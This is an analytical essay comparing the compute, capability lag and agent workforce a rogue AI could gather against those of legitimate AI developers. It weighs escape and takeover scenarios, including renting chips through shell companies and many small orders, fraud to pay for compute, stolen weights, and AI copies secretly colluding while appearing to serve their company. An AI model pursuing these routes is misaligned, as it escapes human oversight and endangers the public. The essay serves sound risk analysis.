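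A rogue AI could also try to earn money to pay for its own compute. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) gives the example of a chip that rents for $1 an hour. An AI that can reliably earn more than that on its own can keep renting more chips to run more copies, so its numbers grow exponentially. One commenter replied that companies would lawfully run the same kind of AI and compete with it until the price of AI services fell, or the cost of compute rose, to the point where the rogue AI had no profit left to expand with. This seems right for honest work, at least in the long run, but it does not apply to fraud and theft, where lawful companies don't compete.

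### Checking who rents the chips

A customer who rents chips depends on a supplier, and governments can regulate suppliers. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Before the rule, Chinese labs could use Nvidia chips in foreign data centers without importing any. Losing rented compute can evidently hurt even a well-funded company. The Business Times reported, from unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to chips in foreign data centers.

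A rogue AI would mostly avoid this rule, which has a different purpose. The rule covers data centers that serve Chinese companies, so it would not apply to a rogue AI renting through a shell company in Brazil. It also leaves out customers whose orders are too small to count as significant, and a rogue AI could keep each order small by using dozens of suppliers. To stop this, governments would need every cloud company to verify every customer, even in countries with little interest in enforcing such a rule. One participant in the discussion of Segerie's post said they had rented 24 H100s the week before without any identity check.

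Partial checks still help. A rogue system could hide 1,000 H100e among many small accounts, but 100,000 would require either hundreds of false identities that all pass the checks or a few very large contracts that somebody will investigate.

### Could rogue AIs hold 5% of the world's chips?

In the same discussion, Segerie thought that AIs able to replicate and adapt on their own would take the world past a point of no return. A skeptical commenter answered that such AIs would live on the fringes of society, constantly pursued, and would have to improve as fast as the leading labs despite having far less compute. Someone else thought the AIs might have more compute than the labs, because a good enough hacker could take over more than 90% of the internet.

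The most detailed reply took a middle position. Its writer thought it could be extremely hard to shut down every rogue AI of roughly human ability, because such AIs could recruit people to buy chips in shops, set up fake startups and split into hundreds of independent cells. But the writer said they were not claiming that rogue AIs could get 5% or more of all GPUs, and expected the AIs' position to worsen as the world handled new chips more carefully. Another participant added that growth would endanger rogue AIs, because the more work they do, the easier they are to detect.

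The figures support the doubts about 5%. Five percent of 16 million H100e is 800,000, eight times the largest of the three rogue fleets. Renting that many at $1.90 an hour would cost about $13 billion a year, more than the proceeds of two Binance thefts even if nothing were lost to laundering. Hacking most of the internet would not be enough either, because most devices on it are much closer in computing power to TV boxes than to H100s. The hyperscalers own most of the compute, so a rogue AI would almost certainly have to get inside their data centers to gain a large share.

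Even the skeptics' case depends on the labs continuing to advance. One commenter worried that if the labs slowed down for safety, rogue AIs with a small share of the chips might overtake them. The reply was that a world able to agree on such a slowdown could probably also agree to cut off the rogue AIs' compute. The commenter accepted this would reduce the risk but thought a complete cutoff might be considerably harder than slowing the labs.

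## What a compute advantage buys in model capability

A developer with 100 times the compute of a rogue AI can train a better model, but not one that is 100 times better. Researchers describe the actual gain with scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the compute that went into training it. The usual form is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the error, typically a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and C is the training compute. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments.

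The exponent α is small. If it is 0.05, an illustrative value, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the error above E, and another tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left. A thousandfold advantage removes 29% in total. Equal multiples of compute therefore reduce the error by roughly equal amounts, a pattern called logarithmic returns.

With logarithmic returns, each added chip increases capability more for the actor that has less compute. A rogue AI that grows from 1,000 to 10,000 H100e gains about as much capability as OpenAI would by growing from 1.7 million to 17 million, which is more than the whole world was operating at the end of 2025.

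### Small steps and real tasks

A small drop in the error rate can still make a large difference to a real task. Suppose a cyberattack takes 300 steps, failing at any one of them ruins it, and a model fails at 1% of steps. About 5% of its attempts would succeed. If a thousandfold increase in compute cut the failure rate per step by the same 29%, about 12% would succeed.

A small increase in compute can also bring a large improvement in some abilities. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of adding three-digit numbers. They also point out that a slight lead can be very valuable when all the value lies in beating an opponent, as in high-speed trading. This would presumably be true of some parts of a fight with a rogue AI.

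More compute can also improve performance by almost nothing once a task is close to solved. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy on the standard test in the early 2000s. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling and expect leaders to slowly lose their advantage after reaching one.

Models may be getting close to a ceiling in ordinary conversation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a site where people vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points and the Chinese company DeepSeek had 1,424. By the Elo formula used in chess, people would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 61% of the time. Hacking seems further from a ceiling. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, while it put their average lag across all capabilities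 since January at four months.

### From a ratio to a lead in months

Developers of frontier models use more training compute every year, and they also get more out of it through better algorithms and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this gain software progress, and measures it by how much less training compute a given capability takes each year. If training compute grows g-fold a year and software improves s-fold, the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of g × s. An actor with the same algorithms but only 1/R of the compute is then behind by

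t = ln R / ln(g × s) years.

With compute growing 5-fold a year and software progress adding another 3-fold, effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, an actor with 1/100 of the frontier's compute trails it by about 1.7 years, and one with 1/1,000 trails by about 2.6 years.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still puts growth in training compute at 5-fold a year in November 2026, with a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold. The rate of software progress is much less certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of about 3- or 4-fold a year. Epoch AI's essay, which also tries to account for the later stages of training, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

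| Annual growth (compute × software) | Lag with 1/10 of the compute | With 1/100 | With 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 3 (older estimate) | 10 months | 20 months | 31 months |
| 5 × 10 (best guess) | 7 months | 14 months | 21 months |
| 5 × 2 (low end for software) | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| 5 × 50 (high end for software) | 5 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 2.5 × 10 (compute growth slows) | 9 months | 17 months | 26 months |

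The last row allows for a slowdown, because training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever and the computing power of new chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year.

Faster software progress shortens the lead in months because the frontier covers the same gap between the two actors' effective compute sooner. Each month of lead therefore represents more effective compute. The frontier score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year and accounts for the whole rise, ten times the compute adds about 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

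The three rogue fleets have to be compared with a single developer, since nobody trains a model on all the world's chips. OpenAI has 17 times as much compute as the largest fleet, 170 times as much as the middle one and 1,700 times as much as the smallest. If both sides put the same share of their compute into training, OpenAI's lead at the best-guess rates is about 9, 16 and 23 months, respectively. Pooling all the world's operating chips would multiply each ratio by nine but add only about seven months to each lead.

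These estimates understate the lead if the rogue AI has to train on scattered machines or loses access to new methods. Missing a year of software progress would put it behind by another factor of ten, or seven months. The estimates overstate the lead if the AI escapes with its own weights, because it then starts near the frontier.

The evidence behind the best guess for software progress is "pretty shoddy", according to the Epoch AI essay. One difficulty is that the same algorithm may improve efficiency less for an actor with little compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale they could explain less than 100-fold. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the same work, attributes most of the gains to innovations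 that help more as training compute increases.

In one comparison described in Epoch AI's essay, the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3×10¹⁶. If this advantage keeps growing at larger scales, the table understates how far behind a small fleet would be. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and a frontier training run uses hundreds of millions of times more.

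### Labs with a tenth of the compute

Chinese labs offer a rough test of the conversion. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The table gives a lag of seven months for a tenfold gap, or ten months with the older estimate. Yet the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have lagged by only four months.

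Distillation, in the loose sense now common of training a model on a stronger model's answers, probably explains part of the difference. The essay estimates that it narrows a tenfold gap severalfold. If it narrowed the gap threefold, the effective gap would be 3.3 to 1, equivalent to just under four months. The fit is close, but the numbers are too rough for the closeness to mean much.

A rogue AI could distill frontier models too, by buying access to them through false accounts. It would not need enormous amounts of text, since about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

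However, distillation works less well on small models. R1 scored 79.8% on a test of competition mathematics. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Developers can also choose not to release their best models.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open-weight models had fallen slightly further behind since October 2025. But Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, and that only ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivaled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Still, a model can do well on these benchmarks without being equally good at hacking.

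### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues explain why capabilities can spread while the leaders stay ahead. Cheaper chips and better algorithms lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). Training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

These improvements also let everyone train a better model for the same money, which is called the performance effect. Those who spend the most therefore discover new capabilities first. By the time smaller actors reach those capabilities, the leaders usually have more advanced ones.

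The access effect is fast at recent rates. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Combined with 10-fold yearly software progress, this cuts the cost of training a model to a given level of capability about 15-fold a year. At these rates, a model that costs $100 million to train now would cost $1 million in about 20 months, or in about three years if software improves only 3-fold a year.

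A rogue fleet of fixed size can gain capability only through better software. If software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability 10-fold a year, a fleet with 1/100 of the frontier's compute would need two years to train what the frontier can train today. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, estimates that the least compute anyone has needed to match an existing capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At that rate, the fleet would need 13 to 20 months. If the rogue AI has to train its own models, defenders have about that long to prepare for a capability they have just discovered.

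Pilz and colleagues make three simplifying assumptions in their model, which they discuss: each actor's spending on compute stays constant, everyone benefits equally from gains in efficiency, and actors can use only models they have trained themselves.

Rising spending on compute favors the leading AI companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A rogue AI would have to expand its own compute at the same pace just to keep from falling further behind in relative terms.

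Gains in efficiency spread, but unevenly. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Finding new methods is harder without compute, because researchers have to test them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers.

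The assumption about access to models is the least realistic. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of six to 12 months earlier. The card's owner has less than a millionth of OpenAI's compute, and at the best-guess rates a gap that large implies a lag of at least three and a half years. The actual lag was much shorter because someone else had trained the models and released the weights. Small open models are often tuned to do well on benchmarks, so the lag in practice may be somewhat longer than 12 months, but it is unlikely to be several years.

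A rogue AI could get within a year or so of the frontier without training anything, as long as developers keep releasing strong open-weight models. Its opponents would still have the better model, but they would be ahead only by months. How much that lead would help them depends on the threat. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed.

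### A weakness in cryptography

In one recent case, large investors in AI were the first to find a danger. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and were withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics.

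Signs of this ability had appeared in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic could publish the details because neither attack affected systems in use.

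Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. That may be just in time, because if open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, they will reach the level of December's closed models in June or July 2027. The unreleased models that made the discovery are probably further ahead of open-weight ones, but they made it some months before the announcement. Organizations with fewer engineers will presumably take longer to switch.

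Two labs found weaknesses separately, so a third may soon do the same. The announcement could speed this up through what Epoch AI's essay on labs with less compute describes as a "four minute mile" effect, in which rivals put more effort into a breakthrough once they know it is possible. But the companies could hardly have persuaded everyone else to hurry without giving a reason. The companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

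The case supports the claim that legitimate actors' larger share of compute and resources makes up for their handicaps, but only against a rogue AI that is behind the frontier. If the model that found a weakness were also the one that escaped, its developer's head start would help very little.

### What a six-week delay costs

Developers can also choose to give up some of their lead to work on safety. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies need to slow down enough to build AI safely. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei reports that Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because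 American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks while the frontier's effective compute grew at a rate of 50-fold a year, the delay would set Anthropic back as much as losing 36% of its compute.

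But Anthropic didn't stop its research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs.

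Waiting after every model causes a longer delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to improve the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of developers keeping such a rule as AI takes over AI research. It estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei proposes for legislation, would delay it by 126 days. The longer delay is about equal to the average lag of open-weight models since January. The delays are this short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

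A rogue AI would not observe a waiting period. A Chinese lab would not observe one set by American law either, which is partly why Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take international coordination. Lifland expects the necessary slowdown to last many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

Still, the six-week delay is worth accepting if the better security prevents even one theft of a frontier model's weights, because whoever stole them would catch up at once.

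## Inference compute as a supply of AI labor

A rogue AI that steals a frontier model has as good a model as legitimate actors do, but they have far more chips and can therefore run more copies at once. Each copy can work as an AI agent, carrying out a task by reading, writing and using software. More chips therefore provide more AI labor.

The size of that workforce is

number of agents = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per agent.

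Operators can partly choose how fast each agent runs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists commercial speeds ranging from 30–35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5 to 50–60 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 50 tokens a second, an agent writes more than 2,000 words a minute. The chips' total output is harder to estimate because it depends on the model and on how much text each agent has to keep in context.

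### Why the same chips can run many agents or few

Epoch AI analyzes Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, running on a rack of 72 linked GB200 chips. The model has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 GB at four bits each. To generate each token, the chips have to read these weights from memory, which takes about 0.87 milliseconds. One read can serve many agents at once, so running them together in a batch is more efficient.

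If B agents each read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000, the rack needs roughly

max(869 + 0.5B, 1.5B) milliseconds.

The first expression is the time for moving data out of memory, and the second is the time for the arithmetic. With 100 agents, memory is the limit and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens a second, rising to 667,000 with 870 agents. Beyond that point, arithmetic is the limit, and adding agents only slows each one down. Real racks produce less than these calculations suggest, and Epoch AI puts the output at about 400,000 tokens a second after comparing its calculations with measured runs.

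Long contexts sharply reduce output. A model stores intermediate results for every token in its context, called the KV cache, and reads them each time it writes another token. Kimi K2.6's cache takes about 280 MB for 8,000 tokens, so about 4.5 GB for 128,000. The model also has to process all the input before it starts answering, and this work grows faster than the length of the input.

A rogue AI with ordinary servers would be at a disadvantage in memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, and the weights take up 500 GB. The remaining 140 GB can hold 31 contexts of 128,000 tokens, or about four per chip. The GB200 rack stores the weights once for all 72 chips and has room for about 40 such contexts per chip. Adjusted for the GB200's higher peak speed, that is still about four times as many as the H100 server can hold per chip.

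### Twenty billion tokens a second, or half a billion

Epoch AI counted 1.9 million Nvidia GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s at the end of 2025, and estimates that they could serve between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second from a model like Kimi K2.6. These were Nvidia's newest chips at the time and made up only about 40% of the computing power sold. The estimate leaves out older Nvidia chips and all chips from Google, Amazon and other designers.

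| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output of the chips counted (tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

The middle row is the most relevant to agents, since a coding agent's request averages about 25,000 tokens of input. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that the model processes all 128,000 tokens afresh for every 1,000 it writes. An agent partway through a long task can keep its cache and process only the new tokens, in which case memory is more likely to be the limit. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations strain the chips' fast memory, so operators have to move part of the cache to slower storage.

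Forty percent of the 20 million H100e sold is 8 million. If the world's other chips produced as many tokens per H100e, the 16 million in operation would produce twice the output in the table. At 50 tokens a second per agent, that gives the following workforces.

| Stock (H100e) | Agents at 8,000 tokens read | At 25,000 | At 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million (legitimate actors) | 800 million | 240 million | 20 million |
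| 100,000 | 5 million | 1.5 million | 125,000 |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 150,000 | 12,500 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 | 1,250 |

Older chips produce less per H100e, so all these figures are somewhat high, probably more so for a rogue AI running on hacked H100s. Most of the legitimate actors' chips are also in use serving paying customers.

The ratios are the same as for chips, from 160 to 1 up to 16,000 to 1, but the absolute numbers matter too. Agents can run around the clock, so 15,000 of them work as many hours as 63,000 full-time employees. Few companies have a security team even a hundredth that size. The smallest of the three fleets would outnumber the staff of a defender who relied on humans alone.

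The defenders' workforce is also growing faster than their stock of chips. Li found 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents, against 2.6-fold growth in peak computing power, so by mid-2026 the average unit of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. If growth was steady, the 240 million agents of December 2025 had become about 500 million by mid-2026.

### What a smaller model does to the count

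Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Each parameter used requires about two operations, so a token takes about 64 billion operations, plus those needed for attention over the context. The same chips could run about ten times as many agents on a model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the cache.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on all the AI hardware made from 2025 through 2027. With today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, which implies 33 million to 167 million agents running nonstop. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, or 11 to 57 times as many.

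If both sides switch to a smaller model, the ratio of their agents stays the same. If only the rogue AI switches, to a model that needs a tenth of the compute per agent, the middle fleet grows from 150,000 agents to 1.5 million, and the defenders' advantage in numbers falls from 1,600:1 to 160:1. The rogue AI would not be ten times as strong, though, because the smaller model's agents would be less capable.

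The defenders may well prefer to run a larger model and have fewer agents. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, which performs about as well as the best models of August 2025. If the defenders used a model that took five times as much compute to run, they would have 48 million agents instead of 240 million.

### Could AIs outnumber people?

Karnofsky estimates on Cold Takes that the machines used to train a human-level model could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The compute used for training would therefore be enough for 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years. A workforce of 300 million is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population by Karnofsky's rough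 count. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on each chip.

The result depends heavily on the size of the training run. All 16 million H100e would need a year at peak speed to perform 10³⁰ operations. Training Grok 4 took one two-thousandth as many. If each copy used 10¹⁴ operations a second, the machines that trained it could run about 160,000 copies for a year.

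No rogue fleet could train such a model, since even 100,000 H100e would take 160 years. The hundreds of millions of copies would first run on legitimate actors' chips and work for those actors. The copies would become a threat only if they turned against people together. Karnofsky openly assumes that they do and leaves the question of why for later.

Without that assumption, the argument favors the defenders, because a rogue AI with 150,000 agents would face 240 million that work for somebody else. The assumption is more plausible for copies of one model, which might well act alike because they have the same weights and so the same flaws. Models from rival developers have less in common, although developers train them in similar ways. Even if only a tenth of the defenders' agents joined the rogue AI, it would gain 24 million, 160 times as many as it started with.

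Karnofsky suggests that AIs inside a company could use its servers for their own purposes while making it look as if they were all working for the company, so the defenders might not know this was happening.

Running fewer agents would not remove the danger either. In Karnofsky's second scenario, people cautiously restrict human-level AI to a tiny part of the world's computing power. The remaining chips would then add nothing to the defenders' AI workforce, and an escaped AI that hacked or rented them would have little competition.

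### Work that more agents cannot speed up

Some jobs divide easily among agents and others don't. If S hours of a job have to happen in order and P hours can be shared among n agents, the job takes

S + P/n hours.

Suppose S is 10 hours and P is 990 hours. With 150,000 agents, the part divided among them takes 24 seconds and the whole job takes just over 10 hours. The defenders, with 240 million agents, or 1,600 times as many, finish less than half a minute sooner.

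Having more agents is a much bigger advantage when nearly all the work can be divided among them. Checking every customer account at the large cloud companies for signs of a rogue AI might be such a job. If it took 240 million hours of work, the defenders' agents could finish in an hour, while 150,000 agents would need more than two months.

Spare chips can also make each agent faster, up to a limit. Epoch AI finds a delay of about 5 milliseconds in every step of text generation, which limits an agent to about 200 steps a second no matter how few others share its rack. In a common technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, which can roughly triple the output per step. An agent might therefore reach 600 tokens a second, 12 times the speed assumed here, and do 10 hours of writing and reasoning in 50 minutes.

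More AI labor would not shorten the time spent waiting on people. Suppose investigators are tracing a rogue AI through ten hacked servers, and each server's logs contain only the address of the next. If every owner takes three hours to agree to hand over the logs, the trace takes 30 hours, whether the investigators have ten agents or ten million. Physical work is limited in much the same way. Agents can design a vaccine or plan the repair of a power grid, but laboratories still have to grow the cells and crews have to install the transformers.

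A rogue AI also has to wait for slow steps, and physical work may be harder for it because it has no crews of its own. But it doesn't have to ask the owners of the ten servers for permission.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Software security offers figures on what happens when AI speeds up one step of a job and people remain responsible for the next. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers its strongest models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also uses its models to search for flaws in open-source software, much of which is maintained by small, often unpaid groups. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, most recently for November 2.

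| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers (some without outside review) | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report.

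Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings gives a lower figure. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By this count, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the reported flaws, compared with 12% using Anthropic's total of 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that maintainers have released patches for 629 findings, but only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The 12% figure is the better measure of repair, although a released patch protects only the users who install it.

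Either way, new reports are arriving much faster than maintainers can deal with them. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic added 11,813 findings between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells its own data on software flaws, and part of the gap exists because many of the reports are recent and patches take time.

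Some of the reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault writes that 19 of the 34 Stenberg had analyzed were not security flaws, and six were minor. Checking findings before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that verifies every finding first, and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. Verifying each finding takes time, which limits how many a project can report.

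More AI labor could ease some of this, since agents can check reports and write patches as well as find flaws. Companies that fix their own software already seem to be benefiting more. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic says that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These are the companies' own accounts, and an internal "issue" may be much smaller than a flaw in a public program. The contrast is still plausible, because a company can order its staff to repair its own code and can install the patch itself, but it can only ask a volunteer to repair theirs.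 The defenders' extra agents are therefore most useful on systems that the defenders already control.

An attacker doesn't need anyone's agreement, and a false alarm wastes only the tokens spent on it. The attacker can also learn from patches. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying patches that had not yet reached users. Releasing more patches therefore gives a rogue AI more flaws to exploit, unless users also install them faster.

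## Whether many weaker systems can match one stronger system

An AI agent that fails at an attack or a repair has usually lost only some tokens, so an actor with many agents can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts produce at least one success 63% of the time, and 300 attempts do so 95% of the time. If the chance is 0.001%, 100 attempts produce a success only 0.1% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 300,000 attempts. So a model that is a thousand times less likely to succeed on each attempt needs about a thousand times as many attempts, which an actor with 1,600 times the chips could run.

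The table applies the formula to the agent counts of the three rogue fleets and the legitimate actors, with one attempt per agent.

| Chance per attempt | 15,000 agents | 150,000 agents | 1.5 million agents | 240 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 14% | 78% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| One in a billion | 0.0015% | 0.015% | 0.15% | 21% |

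If the task is easy enough, even the smallest fleet succeeds, so the defenders gain nothing from their extra agents. The extra agents help most on tasks that are barely possible.

### When attempts fail together

Two models with the same average success rate of 1% can benefit very differently from repeated attempts. If a model has a 1% chance on every problem, a thousand attempts at each will solve nearly all of them. If a model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, a thousand attempts at each will still solve only 1% of them.

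Real models fall somewhere in between. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models try the same problems up to 10,000 times. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of programming contest problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. If its chance of success had been the same on every problem, it would have solved 86% with 10,000 attempts. Pythia, a family of small models, solved none of these problems even with 10,000 attempts at each.

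Still, many attempts by a weaker model did beat one attempt by a stronger model on some tasks. A DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also fixed more bugs than one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about a fifth of the cost.

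Using a variety of models has limited benefit because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies had built them. This makes it less reliable for defenders to use one company's model to catch what another's misses.

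### Recognizing a right answer

Automatic tests showed which bug fixes had worked, but the mathematical word problems had no such check. With 100 attempts per problem, a small Llama model produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of them, and with 10,000 attempts for 98.4%. The best method Brown and colleagues tried for choosing among the answers picked a right one for only 40.5% of the problems with 100 attempts and 41.4% with 10,000.

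A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

An imperfect check also limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose a test accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If a model is right 1% of the time, about half the answers that pass are correct. If it is right 0.001% of the time, only about one in a thousand is. More attempts produce more passing answers but do not change that proportion. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in programming tasks. Weaker models more often wrote code that passed the standard tests but failed stricter ones,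 and many could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy with any number of attempts. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

This probably helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers can usually tell at once whether a break-in worked, but a patch that passes its tests may still leave the system vulnerable.

### Newer models and larger teams

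The UK AI Security Institute has since tested whether newer models do better with one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 a fixed number of tokens per problem, then calculated how the models would do if the same total were split among ten attempts. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect way to check answers.

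On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, splitting the token budget across attempts raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On software tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the score rose only from 67.3% to 70.1%, and this required a total budget of at least 23 to 30 million tokens, because with less, each attempt was too short to make much progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath, though that comparison used just 12 problems. When a task requires first understanding a large program or network, one agent may therefore do more in a single long run than ten agents that each start from nothing.

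On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model resubmit answers within one run raised its score by 25 points when it learned whether each answer was right, but by only nine points without that feedback.

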